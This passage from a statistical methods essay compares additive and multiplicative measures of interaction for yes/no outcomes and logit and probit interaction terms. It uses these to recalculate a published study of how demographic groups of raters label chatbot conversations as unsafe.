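Each RR is the risk among people with both factors, or with only one, divided by the risk among people with neither. In the Hammond data, the RERI is 53.27 − 10.72 − 4.83 + 1 = 38.7, so the additive interaction is 38.7 times the risk of an unexposed non-smoker. An RERI above 0 is enough to prove a sufficient cause interaction under monotonicity, and an RERI above 1 is enough without that assumption. If the RERI is above 2, some people would get the disease with both factors but not with only one or neither, and this also holds without monotonicity.

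The RERI always has the same sign as the additive interaction, but its size is harder to interpret. VanderWeele and Knol give an example in which the additive interaction is 2 percentage points in both men and women, but the RERI is 1 for men and 2 for women, only because the women's baseline risk is half the men's.

Researchers could use these tests on AI ratings to study two features of the content, such as a slur and a threat. If 20% of raters object to the slur alone, 25% to the threat alone and 60% to the two together, then at least 15% object only to the combination. But if half the raters object to each feature alone, the test that does not assume monotonicity cannot succeed, because p₁₁ would have to exceed 100%. Monotonicity is also doubtful for text, because adding a second feature can make the first look like satire or fiction.

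### Why the additive scale is not the scale of mechanism

Even a proven sufficient cause interaction does not show that two factors physically interact. VanderWeele and Knol describe a cancer that develops in two independent stages, each with a probability of 1%. One factor raises the probability of the first stage to 2%, another raises the probability of the second stage to 5%, and neither changes what the other does. The risk of cancer is 0.01% with neither factor, 0.02% with the first, 0.05% with the second and 0.10% with both, so there is a positive interaction on the additive scale and none on the risk ratio scale.

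A rater may also reach a safety label in two steps. To object to the "lynching tree" conversation, a rater has to notice the allusion and then consider it serious. Suppose that 40% of group A and 80% of group B notice an allusion, and that in both groups a quarter of those who notice object to a mild version and three quarters to a severe one. Between the mild and severe versions, the objection rate rises from 10% to 30% in group A and from 20% to 60% in group B. The rise in percentage points is twice as large in group B, although people who notice the allusion react to its severity in the same way in both groups. For judgments made this way, the scale without an interaction is the risk ratio, which is 3 in both groups.

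Toxicologists use another definition of "no interaction". Howard and Webster (2012), in *Contrasting Theories of Interaction in Epidemiology and Toxicology*, describe a thought experiment that both fields use. A dose of one chemical is divided in half, and the halves are treated as two chemicals. They cannot interact, because they are the same substance. But if the dose-response curve is not a straight line, the effect of the whole dose is not the sum of the effects of the halves. Epidemiologists have inferred from this that factors without an interaction must have linear dose-response curves. Toxicologists instead add the doses of chemicals that act in the same way, then use the curve to find the effect. Their rule has the same form as the latent-scale model of labels.

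*Prediction and Interaction in Complex Disease Genetics* is more sceptical, calling most mathematical models of joint risk "convenient fictions" that a large enough sample would reject. On this view, an interaction reveals something about mechanism only if the model it departs from describes a mechanism. The same is true of preference data. Evidence that raters notice first and judge afterwards would be a reason to use risk ratios, but the label rates alone don't provide that evidence.

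### Why researchers usually report ratios

VanderWeele and Knol suspect that researchers mostly report ratios because ratios are convenient. Logistic regression keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1, and standard software prints its interaction terms on the odds scale. Models that add up risks often fail to produce an answer when researchers include other variables. In a review of 75 studies from leading epidemiology journals, 61% assessed whether an effect differed between groups, but only one reported an additive measure.

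Case-control studies, which compare people who already have a disease with people without it, provide a better reason. Since the researchers decide how many of each to recruit, the share of ill people in the data does not reflect the real risk. If they recruit every patient but only one in a hundred healthy people, the odds of disease are multiplied by 100 in both the exposed and the unexposed. The odds ratio therefore stays the same, while risk differences and risk ratios change.

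That reason rarely applies to preference data, because researchers usually know how many judgments each group made and can calculate all four rates. It would apply to an archive that kept every output that users flagged but only a small sample of the rest.

Epidemiologists often treat odds ratios from case-control studies as if they were risk ratios. In *Quantifying and estimating additive measures of interaction from case-control data*, Hössjer, Alfredsson and colleagues (2017) note that the approximation is good when the disease risk is small. In the Hammond data, where the highest risk is 0.6%, the two ratios are almost identical because the share of people who survive barely differs between groups. A common rule is that the approximation is acceptable if the outcome is rarer than 10% in every group. "Unsafe" labels are often far more common than that, and for the lynching-tree conversation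 the odds ratio was more than twice the risk ratio.

When labels are common, a RERI calculated from odds ratios can even have the wrong sign. Suppose severity raises group A's rate from 10% to 30% and group B's from 30% to 45%. Group B's rate rises 5 points less than group A's, and the correct RERI is −0.5. Using odds ratios in the formula gives +0.65.

Medical researchers sometimes report misleading odds ratios too. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011) examined 193 randomized trials with a yes/no main outcome. Twenty-four reported an odds ratio, and in five of these it differed from the risk ratio by more than 100%.

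Risk ratios have limited room to vary when a label is common. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* explains that a risk ratio cannot be larger than 1 divided by the baseline rate, because a rate cannot rise above 100%. If one group calls 70% of mild outputs unsafe and another calls 10% unsafe, their risk ratios for severity can be at most 1.43 and 10, respectively. The difference in baseline rates therefore nearly determines which group will have the larger risk ratio.

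Ratios help identify which effects are specific to a cause. In 1959, Cornfield and colleagues showed that smoking multiplied the risk of lung cancer much more than the risk of other diseases, while the increases in absolute risk looked similar across diseases. Suppose a new version of an AI model raises the share of outputs that raters flag as hateful from 1% to 5%, and the share they flag as misinformation from 30% to 34%. Both rise by 4 points, but an engineer looking for the fault would do better to start with the fivefold increase in hateful outputs.

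### Which measure stays the same across populations

Supporters of ratios also argue that ratios vary less from one population to another than risk differences do. Much of the evidence comes from meta-analyses, which combine several studies of the same treatment. Engels and colleagues tested 125 meta-analyses and found statistically significant variation between studies in 47% when they used risk differences and in 35% when they used odds ratios.

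A test can also find more variation on one scale than on another because it has more statistical power on that scale. Shrier, Poole and VanderWeele, in *Is the risk difference really a more heterogeneous measure?*, simulated a treatment that has no effect in one population, where 20.6% recover either way, and raises recovery from 27% to 46% in another. The treatment effect therefore differs between the populations on every scale. With 75 people in each treatment arm, the test detects this difference 47% of the time with risk differences and 35% of the time with odds ratios, the same percentages that Engels and colleagues found.

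Larger studies have not settled the matter. Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes of the risk difference, relative risk, and odds ratio*, analyzed 64,929 meta-analyses using I², the percentage of variation between studies that sampling error does not explain. I² was higher for risk differences than for ratios in about 40% of them and lower in 10 to 15%. But I² depends on the precision of the studies, just as the power of a test does, and Zhao and colleagues present their results only as supporting evidence. A second measure, which does not grow with sample size, also indicated more variation in risk differences, but it becomes unreliable when the average effect is close to zero. Ratios may well be somewhat more stable in medicine, but it is unclear by how much.

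Schmidt, Dudbridge and Groenwold (2018) accepted the point about power but objected that the critics had left out theoretical reasons for expecting odds ratios to vary less. Wang (2022), in *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations*, replies that these reasons concern a different property, variation independence. An odds ratio can take any positive value whatever the baseline rate, whereas a group with a baseline rate of 70% cannot gain more than 30 percentage points. But this difference in possible values doesn't show that real odds ratios stay the same when the baseline changes.

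Doi and colleagues proposed that clinical researchers replace risk ratios with odds ratios, which they regarded as "portable" between populations. In *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"* (2021), Xiao, Chu and colleagues examined how both ratios were related to baseline risk in 20,198 meta-analyses and rejected the proposal. They called the argument for portability circular, because it starts from a model with a constant odds ratio and then shows that the odds ratio is constant in that model. They also found meta-analyses in which the risk ratio was portable and the odds ratio was not.

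Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, ask how much researchers need to know to apply a result to a new population. For the risk difference, they need to adjust only for characteristics that change the effect and are more or less common in the new population. For other measures, they generally also need to adjust for characteristics that affect only the baseline risk. There are exceptions, such as the paper's example of a blood pressure drug that cuts the risk of stroke by 40% both in patients with a baseline risk of 1.5% and in patients with a baseline risk of 20%. The risk ratio applies to both groups without adjustment, while the risk difference is 0.6 percentage points in the first group and 8 in the second.

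Odds ratios have a further disadvantage, called non-collapsibility. The odds ratio for a whole population need not be an average of the odds ratios for its parts. Suppose severity raises the rate of "unsafe" labels from 10% to 40% in one half of a rater pool and from 60% to 90% in the other. The odds ratio is 6 in each half, but in the whole pool the rate rises from 35% to 65%, which gives an odds ratio of 3.4. The rise in percentage points is 30 in each half and 30 overall. Comparing odds ratios between a uniform group and a mixed group may therefore show an interaction that arises only because one group is mixed.

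Colnet and colleagues also show that the most stable measure can be one that few people report. Their example is Russian roulette, which kills one in six of those who would otherwise survive, so the ratio of survival rates is the same whatever the baseline risk. A severe detail in a chatbot's reply might work similarly, leading a third of the raters who would otherwise have said "safe" to say "unsafe". If 10% of group A and 40% of group B would have said "unsafe" without the detail, 40% and 60% would say it with the detail. Group A has the larger change in percentage points, risk ratio and odds ratio, even though the detail changed the same share of "safe" labels in both groups. Only the ratio of "safe" labels, which is two thirds in each group, shows no interaction.

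The medical evidence concerns treatments and diseases, so it cannot show which measure stays constant between groups of raters. Researchers would have to find that out by comparing the effects of severity across many sets of outputs and many rater pools.

### Interaction and effect modification

Epidemiologists distinguish interaction from effect modification, though statisticians would call both interactions. In *On the distinction between interaction and effect modification* (2009), VanderWeele defines interaction in terms of two interventions, such as stopping smoking and removing asbestos. Effect modification involves one intervention whose effect differs between subgroups. For example, a drug might work better in people with red hair because a gene affects both hair color and the response to the drug. Hair color would help doctors decide whom to treat, but dyeing a patient's hair would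 not change the drug's effect.

When the effect of an output's severity differs between raters' demographic groups, the difference is a case of effect modification. Researchers can show someone a milder or a more severe output, but they can't assign that person a different age or ethnicity. The finding therefore doesn't show that group membership itself causes the difference, which education, religion or time spent online might explain. For the same reason, the tests for sufficient causes do not apply to group and severity, since they require unconfounded effects of both factors.

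*The use of race and ethnicity in air pollution epidemiology*, a review of 107 studies of race and ethnicity as effect modifiers, advises against adjusting for other differences between the groups, because those differences are part of the effect modification. If one group of raters reacts more strongly to severe content because its members are older, a developer who serves that group still needs to know about the stronger reaction. Adjusting for age would instead show whether the groups would differ if their ages were the same.

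Researchers need to deal with factors confounded with severity. If the severe conversations in a dataset are mostly about race and the mild ones mostly about health, a group that appears to react to severity may be reacting to the topic. Having every rater judge every conversation doesn't solve this.

### Reporting both scales

No single scale suits every purpose, and Kowall and colleagues point out that the main reporting guidelines for medical trials and observational studies ask for both absolute and relative effects. Yet *Inappropriate Evaluation of Effect Modifications Based on Categorical Outcomes*, a review of 52 trials, found that even high-impact medical journals often published results on effect modification only on the relative scale.

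VanderWeele and Knol recommend a format that the two had proposed in 2012. It has four parts:

- the risk or the effect for every combination of the two factors, compared with a single reference category;
- the effect of each factor at each level of the other;
- the interaction on both the additive and the multiplicative scale, with confidence intervals and p-values;
- the confounders for which the researchers adjusted, and whether they did so for one factor or both.

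Here is the format for the invented rates of 10%, 30%, 30% and 60%, assuming 1,000 independent labels for each.

| | Benign outputs | Severe outputs | Effect of severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% (reference) | 30% (+20 points, risk ratio 3) | +20 points, risk ratio 3 |
| Group B | 30% (+20 points, risk ratio 3) | 60% (+50 points, risk ratio 6) | +30 points, risk ratio 2 |
| Gap between B and A | +20 points, risk ratio 3 | +30 points, risk ratio 2 | |

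The additive interaction is 10 points (95% interval 4.6 to 15.4, p = 0.0003). The multiplicative interaction, which is group B's risk ratio divided by group A's, is 0.67 (0.53 to 0.84, p = 0.0007). Both are statistically significant, but in opposite directions. For the fourth part, researchers would list the topics or other output features they adjusted for, and state that they did not adjust for differences between the groups.

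Many papers report only the effects within each group instead of using a single reference category. Here those effects would be risk ratios of 3 and 2, and readers couldn't tell from them that group B objects to benign outputs as often as group A objects to severe ones, or that group B has the larger increase in percentage points.

With the full table, readers can choose the measure that fits their decision. A developer who wants to know how many people a change would affect needs percentage points, while a moderator who wants to know how much to infer from a single label needs ratios. If benign and severe outputs are equally common, an output with an "unsafe" label from group A is three times as likely to be severe as benign, and one with an "unsafe" label from group B is twice as likely. A "safe" label is more informative from group B, whose rate of "safe" labels falls from 70% for benign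 outputs to 40% for severe ones, than from group A, whose rate falls from 90% to 70%.

A developer can predict how a new market will react without choosing an effect measure. Colnet and colleagues describe a method that works for any measure. It estimates the rates within each subgroup, weights them by the subgroups' shares of the new population, and only then calculates a difference or a ratio. If half the users in the new market resemble group A and half resemble group B, the predicted rate is 20% for benign outputs and 45% for severe ones. This works only if people in each subgroup judge outputs as their counterparts in the original study did. The developer can check this by collecting a small sample of ratings in the new market.

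## Social scientists on logit and probit interactions

Economists, sociologists and political scientists who study a yes/no outcome usually have many variables, some of them continuous, so they fit a logit or probit regression rather than compare four rates in a table. They include the product of two variables in the regression and report an interaction if its coefficient is statistically significant. Many have then described the interaction in terms of probabilities, although the coefficient does not measure it on that scale.

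### What the coefficient leaves out

Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, worked out what the interaction in probabilities is. By 2017 their short article was the tenth most cited economics paper of the century, according to Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*. Take the earlier model of "unsafe" labels and add a product term with coefficient d:

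p = F(a + bX + cZ + dXZ).

On the latent scale, one more unit of X moves the judgment by b + dZ, so d is exactly the interaction. On the probability scale, a small increase in X changes p at the rate (b + dZ)·F′, which economists call the marginal effect of X. The interaction is the change in this marginal effect as Z changes. Since Z appears both in the bracket and in F′, the product rule gives two terms:

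∂²p/∂X∂Z = d·F′ + (b + dZ)(c + dX)·F″.

The first term converts the coefficient to the probability scale. The second comes from the bend in the curve and reduces to the earlier b·c·F″ when d is zero.

Suppose X is the severity of an output from 0 to 4 and Z is the rater's age in decades above 20, in a logit model with the invented coefficients a = −3, b = 1, c = 0.5 and d = −0.1. Because d is negative, the log-odds rise less with severity for older raters, whatever the content. For a 40-year-old rater, the last three columns give percentage points per step of severity and decade of age.

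| Severity | Rate of "unsafe" | d·F′ | Term from the bend | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | −1.05 | +3.20 | +2.15 |
| 1 | 23% | −1.78 | +3.06 | +1.28 |
| 2 | 40% | −2.40 | +1.14 | −1.26 |
| 3 | 60% | −2.40 | −0.76 | −3.16 |
| 4 | 77% | −1.78 | −0.76 | −2.54 |

The same negative coefficient, d = −0.1, makes the effect of severity in percentage points grow with age for mild content and shrink with age for severe content.

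Some researchers convert d into probabilities by treating the product XZ as a separate variable and calculating its marginal effect. This gives only d·F′, which has the wrong sign in the first two rows. *Stata tip 87* (2010) explains that this is a mistake because an interaction is the change in the effect of X as Z changes, which usually differs from the derivative with respect to XZ.

Statistical significance also differs. The usual test is of whether d is zero, but the interaction in probabilities depends on all four coefficients and on the values of X and Z, so it can be significant for one kind of rater and content but not for another.

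Ai and Norton looked at 72 economics articles from 1980 to 1999 and found none that interpreted the interaction coefficient correctly. In *Best Practices for Estimating, Interpreting, and Presenting Nonlinear Interaction Effects*, Mize (2019) examined 53 articles with such interactions in the *American Sociological Review* between 2004 and 2016, and 50 of them relied on the coefficient alone to decide whether the interaction was significant. In 2018 the journal's editors declared that "the case is closed" and told authors to stop drawing conclusions about significance from the coefficient.

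### Probabilities or coefficients

Mize argues against the coefficient on the stated assumption that researchers want to know about an outcome in its "natural" metric, which for a yes/no outcome is the probability. If 40% of men and 60% of women voted, most readers want to know the difference of 20 percentage points rather than the odds ratio of 2.25.

Mize recommends calculating how much each person's predicted probability changes when one variable changes, then averaging these changes within each group to get the group's average marginal effect. The researcher then tests whether the gap between these averages, called the "second difference", differs from zero. The researcher still has to decide whom to average over. Meyer and Wu (2026), in *Misleading Estimates from Nonlinear Models with a Binary Outcome*, warn that averages over the full sample can mislead when the question concerns only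 part of it. For example, a developer asking how older raters react should average over older raters and the outputs they are likely to see.

The course page *Testing for interaction via average change in probabilities* applies Mize's method to 563,089 traffic stops in San Francisco and uses the result to criticize the method. In a logit model with a product term for race and sex, the rate at which police searched vehicles is 10.4 percentage points higher for Black men than for other men, and 4.4 points higher for Black women than for other women. The difference between these gaps, called the second difference, is 6.0 points. Without the product term, the model has no interaction in log-odds by construction, yet the second difference is still 4.8 points and highly significant. The curvature of the logit model alone produces this interaction, so a significant result was almost certain in a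 sample this large.

In *Testing hypotheses about interaction terms in nonlinear models*, Greene (2010) similarly argued that tests about marginal effects and interaction terms are not necessarily informative, and suggested ways of examining the effects without such tests. Researchers could calculate the probabilities that matter to them and show how those probabilities change, as in the table above.

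Others defend the coefficient. Hess, Hu and Blair, in *On Testing Moderation Effects in Experiments Using Logistic Regression*, suggest that researchers can state their hypothesis in log-odds, so that the coefficient tests it. *Model dependence of statistical interactions for binary outcomes*, another page from the same course, argues that if a researcher believes the logit model best describes how the variables produce the outcome, then log-odds are also the right metric for interactions. Grossmann (2025), in *The Problem with Interactions*, objects that Ai and Norton, Mize and others assume the probability scale is the quantity of interest, which is "precisely the question at issue".

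Grossmann is right that the calculus does not settle whether researchers should want the interaction in probabilities. Ai and Norton proved only that d is not that interaction. The argument from a natural metric works best when the outcome matters in itself, like a vote or a police search. Safety labels are often different, because raters produce them only when asked, and researchers collect them as evidence of what the raters think. A claim about how strongly people perceive harm is a claim about the latent judgment, so d is the better candidate for measuring it.

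However, it is a better candidate only if the model is right. Log-odds are a sensible measure of judgment if the logit curve connects judgments to labels, and few researchers who use logit have any evidence that it does. The coefficients also depend on how noisy each group's judgments are, a problem the sociologist Paul Allison raised in 1999.

### Two correct answers

Sometimes the two camps would give opposite answers about the same groups. Bloome and Ang (2022), in *Is the Effect Larger in Group A or B?*, call this "flipped signs" and give the effect of education on mortality as an example of a comparison that can reverse between scales. About a third of the articles in *Demography* in 2018 and 2019 used models in which this can happen. Bloome and Ang provide inequalities for detecting it.

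For a small change in severity and a logit link, such an inequality is easy to derive. The effect in percentage points is a group's coefficient times p(1 − p), where p is its current rate. If severity raises the rate in both groups, group B has the larger coefficient but the smaller effect in percentage points when

1 < b_B/b_A < p_A(1 − p_A) / [p_B(1 − p_B)].

If half of group A and a tenth of group B object, the right-hand side is 0.25/0.09, or about 2.8. The effect on the log-odds could then be up to about 2.8 times as large in group B as in group A, and B would still gain fewer percentage points.

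*Model dependence of statistical interactions for binary outcomes* includes a real example that uses the donations of 46,510 American professors to test whether those in more Republican districts are more likely to give to a Republican presidential candidate than to a Democratic one. For each point of Republican lean, the log-odds of giving to the Republican rise by 0.028 for men and 0.039 for women. In a linear regression, the probability rises by 0.22 percentage points for men and 0.13 for women. The increase is therefore larger for women in the first model and larger for men in the second, and both differences are significant at the 0.1% level.

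The linear regression fits these data badly in places, and even predicts negative probabilities for women in the most Democratic districts. The reversal also occurs within the logit model, so bad fit does not explain it. In a district that leans Republican by 5 points, the logit curves put the rate at about 11% for men and 5% for women. The ratio of the coefficients is 1.4, which is less than the right-hand side of the inequality, about 2.1. Men's rate therefore rises faster in percentage points, even though women's rises faster in log-odds.

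In the raw traffic-stop data, police searched the vehicles of 1.95% of non-Black women, 3.83% of non-Black men and 7.27% of Black women. If race and sex did not interact, the search rate for Black men would be 9.2% on the probability scale, 12.2% on the probit scale, 13.6% on the logit scale and 14.2% on the risk-ratio scale. The actual rate was 15.6%, so being male raised the search rate more among Black drivers than among non-Black drivers on all four scales.

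### The dispute over compression

Political scientists use the term "compression" for the flattening of logit and probit curves near 0% and 100%, and they have argued about whether it counts as an interaction worth reporting.

Berry, DeMeritt and Esarey (2010), in *Testing for Interaction in Binary Logit and Probit Models*, challenged the usual practice of requiring a significant product term as evidence of interaction when the hypothesis is about the probability of an event. For example, a researcher may expect severity to make little difference in a group that already objects to nearly everything. A logit model can represent this without a product term, because its curve flattens as the probability nears one. If the researcher wants to know how many more people will object, this compression is as real as any other interaction.

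Rainey disagreed about how to test for it, arguing in *Compression and Conditional Effects* (2015) that leaving out the product term biases researchers towards finding an interaction, sometimes heavily, if they are wrong about compression. In an invented example, severity raises group A's rate of "unsafe" labels from 5% to 20% and group B's from 30% to 45%. Both rise by 15 points, so there is no interaction in percentage points. But a logit model without a product term, fitted to equal numbers of labels from each combination of group and severity, gives rises of 9.4 points in A and 20.6 points in B. The researcher would report an interaction of about 11 points that comes entirely from the assumed curve.

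With a product term, the model reproduces all four rates and correctly gives an interaction of zero in percentage points. The coefficient d is then −0.91, so in this case describing the absence of an interaction in probabilities requires a large product term. Including the term reduces statistical power. Rainey accepts this in the online appendix but replies that a test that gains power by producing more false positives overstates the evidence.

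Rainey has the stronger argument about testing, because a model that assumes compression cannot provide evidence for it, though compression may well be real. Romero (2014), in *Where do Moderation Terms Come from*, gives compatible advice to start with the product term and remove it only if a likelihood-ratio test allows.

The product term does not show which link is correct, though, because with two groups and two levels of severity, the linear, logit and probit models all reproduce the four rates exactly once they include it. With continuous variables, the models make different predictions, and using the wrong one can be misleading. Berry, DeMeritt and Esarey (2016), in *Bias and Overconfidence in Parametric Models of Interactive Processes*, simulated situations in which theory is too weak to determine the shape of the relationship. Many models, including commonly used ones, produced 95%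 confidence intervals for the interaction that were far too narrow.

### How the wrong model produces an interaction

Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, measured how often researchers would find an interaction that was absent from the model that generated the data. They drew two uncorrelated, normally distributed predictors, generated yes/no outcomes from a logit model with no product term, and fitted linear and logit regressions that each included one. They repeated this 10,000 times for each set of conditions, with samples of 250 to 1,000.

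The interaction was significant in about 5% of the logit regressions, as expected for a test at the 5% level. The same was true of the linear regressions when the outcome had a prevalence of 50%. But when "yes" had a probability of 88% for a person with average values of both predictors, the linear regressions produced false positives far more often, especially in larger samples. With coefficients of 1 for both predictors, their false-positive rate is roughly 60% for 250 observations and above 99% for 1,000, according to a large-sample calculation.

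Domingue and colleagues explain the result by expanding the logistic curve as a series. In the notation used above, the third-order part of the series contains the term −(abc/8)·XZ, although the original model has no XZ term. If both predictors raise the probability, this spurious interaction is negative for common outcomes (a > 0) and positive for rare ones (a < 0). Robust standard errors do not help, because the estimate itself is wrong. Domingue and colleagues cite a study of genes, trauma and depression in which the interaction was significant in a linear model but not in a logistic one.

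Domingue and colleagues define the truth as the absence of a product term in log-odds, so an interaction can count as "false" even though the probabilities in their simulations do contain one. A researcher who uses a linear regression to ask about percentage points is detecting that real interaction, if only roughly, but would be wrong to present it as an interaction in the underlying process. The mistake is harder to excuse in their simulations with a floor, like the one at the bottom of a rating scale. There, the underlying effects add up, but every value below a certain point is recorded as that point, and a linear regression on the resulting scores again finds interactions.

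A different error can occur even when the outcome is measured on a good scale. Suppose an outcome equals X² plus noise, so Z has no effect, but X and Z are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. A linear regression on X, Z and their product gives the product a coefficient of 0.8. This happens because people with high values of X tend to have high values of Z, so XZ is correlated with the missing X². Simonsohn's *Interacting With Curves* (2024) simulates 300 scenarios with curved effects but no interaction. In realistic situations, the false-positive rate can reach 100%, and the estimated effects can have the wrong sign. Simonsohn recommends models that estimate the curves from the data instead of assuming straight lines. Matuschek and Kliegl (2017) describe the same problem in large experimental datasets, for curves of any shape.

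Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu (2019) had already criticized the usual linear model in *How Much Should We Trust Estimates from Multiplicative Interaction Models?*. They replicated 46 interactions from 22 political science publications and found that the model's assumptions often failed. Simonsohn argued that unmodelled curves also cause problems for their replacement methods. *A Response to Recent Critiques of Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu (2019)* (2025) replies that the critiques never clearly define the causal quantity an interaction is supposed to be, and that they fail once that quantity is defined.

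Serrano-Serrat (2026), in *Quantities of Interest for Interactions*, distinguishes two such quantities. Suppose that harm ratings in both groups equal the square of severity, but group A sees outputs with a severity between 0 and 2 and group B sees outputs between 2 and 4. The average rise per step of severity is 2 in group A and 6 in group B. Group B reacts three times as strongly to the content it sees, but the two groups would react identically to the same content. A developer might need either comparison, but only the one that holds content fixed shows whether the people themselves differ.

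Every rater in the DICES data judged every conversation, so all groups saw the same range of severity. Participants in Petrova and colleagues' study held their own conversations with the models, so groups may differ in their average reactions only because they talked about different things.

### What "more sensitive" has to mean

The claim that one group is "more sensitive" to severe harm doesn't specify a quantity. If it means that severity increases the share of people who object by more in that group than in another, the quantity is a second difference in percentage points, calculated for a stated set of outputs. The author then has to argue that those outputs and raters resemble those a developer will encounter. The statistical significance of the coefficient on the product term is irrelevant to this claim.

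If the claim is about how far the same change in content moves people's judgment, the relevant quantity is the interaction on the latent scale. This choice needs more justification because the author must have a reason to think that the chosen link describes how judgments become labels, and the fact that the software reports log-odds is not such a reason. The author should also check whether the interaction keeps its sign with another plausible link.

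The sentence that reports the finding should also name the scale. For the professors, an accurate version would be that a more Republican district raises men's rate of Republican donations by more percentage points, but multiplies women's odds of a Republican donation by a larger factor. Readers can check that statement, though it is clumsier than saying that one sex is more sensitive to its surroundings.

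## A chatbot safety study recalculated on four scales

Homan and colleagues analyzed 101,286 safety labels that 252 raters gave to 1,340 conversations between people and a chatbot. They concluded that Indigenous and South Asian raters are particularly sensitive to harmful content, and that the gap between women and men runs in opposite directions in different ethnic groups. Both conclusions are about interactions. They fitted a probit model, described the results as odds ratios and illustrated them with percentages. They also published enough coefficients to recalculate the main findings on each scale.

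### The raters, the conversations and the model

The labels come from three phases. In phases 1 and 2, two pools of 96 raters from the US and India judged the same 990 conversations. In phase 3, 104 raters, all in the US, judged 350 new conversations, a higher share of which were clearly unsafe. According to Aroyo and colleagues, raters answered 24 safety questions per conversation in the first two phases and 16 in the third.

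There are many labels, but some groups contain few people. There were 48 White, 46 South Asian, 36 Latine, 30 Black, 24 East Asian, 11 multiracial and 10 Indigenous raters, and 44 people did not report an ethnicity. Experts also rated 656 of the conversations for harm, calling 153 benign, 83 debatable, 154 moderate and 266 extreme.

Homan and colleagues used a cumulative probit model, which assumes a latent impression of harm and two thresholds. A rater answers "safe" if the impression is below the lower threshold, "unsafe" if it is above the upper one, and "unsure" if it is in between. The model is multilevel, so each rater and each conversation shifts the impression by its own amount. It is Bayesian, so each coefficient has a 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right.

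One of the two final models covers all the conversations and includes phase. The other covers the 656 conversations with expert ratings and includes severity instead. In both, ethnicity interacts with gender, age, education, and either phase or severity. Both models use the same thresholds and noise level for every group. Mishra and colleagues deliberately avoid a common latent scale in their analysis of safety ratings.

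For a typical rater and a typical conversation, the probability of an "unsafe" label is

P(unsafe) = Φ(η − τ),

where η is the sum of the coefficients that apply, τ is the upper threshold and Φ is the probit curve. For millennial men with a college degree, this formula gives 7% in phase 1 and 13% in phase 3 if they are White, and 11% and 63% if they are South Asian. Homan and colleagues report the same four rates, so the formula reads their coefficients correctly. The captions of their two longest coefficient tables appear to be interchanged, because the table described as the phase model lists the severity coefficients and the other lists the phase coefficients.

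### Probit coefficients labeled as odds ratios

Exponentiating a logit coefficient gives an odds ratio, but exponentiating a probit coefficient does not give an odds ratio or any other familiar quantity. Homan and colleagues exponentiated their probit coefficients and labeled the results odds ratios. They then described several of these results as how many times more "likely" a group was to say "unsafe".

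Homan and colleagues' figure for Indigenous raters has a second problem. They say that these raters are 1.97 times more likely than White raters to find extreme content more unsafe. They got 1.97 by cubing 1.254, presumably because there are three steps from benign to extreme. But the coefficient behind 1.254 describes a linear trend in the coding that the R software uses for ordered categories. With four categories, each step is worth 0.447 times the coefficient, so all three steps together are worth 1.34 times the coefficient, not 3 times.

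The last column of this table reconstructs what the coefficients imply.

| Published statement | Where the number comes from | What the coefficients imply |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous raters are 1.97 times more likely than White raters to find extreme content more unsafe | 1.254 cubed | Severity has an odds ratio 1.4 times as large for Indigenous raters, and about the same risk ratio |
| South Asian raters are 3.31 times more likely than White raters to find phase 3 content more unsafe | Exponential of 1.197 | The change of phase has an odds ratio 6.7 times as large for South Asian raters, and a risk ratio 3 times as large |
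| East Asian women are 53.5% less likely than White men to say "unsafe" | 1 minus the exponential of −0.766 | 2% against 9% in phase 1, but 17% against 16% in phase 3 |
| Indigenous raters with at most a high school education are 3.12 times more likely than White raters to say "unsafe" | Exponential of 1.136 | 60% against 9% |
| Each older age group gives 35% fewer "safe" labels | 1 minus the exponential of −0.430 | Older raters give fewer "unsafe" labels: 17% in Gen Z, 7% among millennials and 6% among older raters |

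On the odds scale, the published numbers understate the phase effect for South Asian raters and overstate the severity effect for Indigenous raters. The figure for East Asian women is wrong in a different way. It uses only the interaction between ethnicity and gender, but a comparison with White men also has to include the separate effects of being East Asian and of being a woman, and the effect of the phase.

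The education result is very uncertain on every scale. Its interval on the latent scale runs from −0.23 to 2.75, and the result depends on dividing ten Indigenous raters by education. The data are compatible with no effect, although Homan and colleagues call the result "striking".

### Indigenous raters and extreme content

The severity model gives the most direct evidence on whether groups react differently to harm. Homan and colleagues found that only Indigenous raters showed a "certain and meaningful" difference from White raters. Indigenous women's rate of "unsafe" labels rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones. For White women, Homan and colleagues report only the size of the rise, 11 percentage points.

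We can reconstruct the missing rates from the coefficients. Among millennial women with a degree, the rate rises from 6.3% to 16.9% for White women and from 19.6% to 51.5% for Indigenous women. The 51.5% is slightly below the published 53%, probably because the reconstruction uses the median of each coefficient separately.

| Scale | Change for White women | Change for Indigenous women | Chance that the Indigenous change is larger |
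|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10.6 points | 31.8 points | over 99% |
| Latent scale (probit) | 0.57 | 0.89 | 99% |
| Log-odds | 1.11 (odds ratio 3.0) | 1.47 (odds ratio 4.3) | about 94% |
| Risk ratio | 2.7 | 2.6 | a little under 50% |

The chances in the last column are rough because they allow for uncertainty about the interaction but hold everything else fixed at its estimate. Still, the strength of the evidence clearly depends on the scale. In percentage points, Indigenous women react three times as strongly to extreme content as White women, and the difference is beyond reasonable doubt if the model is right. In risk ratios there is no difference, because extreme content multiplies the rate by about 2.7 in both groups.

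The logit and probit scales also give noticeably different results. White women's rates are close to zero, where the logit scale stretches distances more than the probit scale does, so their reaction looks larger in log-odds and closer to that of Indigenous women. A 95% interval for the interaction in log-odds would run from about −0.1 to 0.8, so an analyst using log-odds might have reported no clear effect.

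Roughly half of the 21-point gap between Indigenous and White women's rises comes from the curve alone, and would exist even if the two groups had reacted identically on the latent scale. If Indigenous women had started from their own baseline of 20% but moved only as far along the latent scale as White women did, their rate would have reached 39%, a rise of 19 points. By this calculation, about 9 points of the gap come from the higher baseline and 12 from a larger latent shift. Giving White women the Indigenous women's shift first instead attributes about 12 points to the baseline and 9 to the shift.

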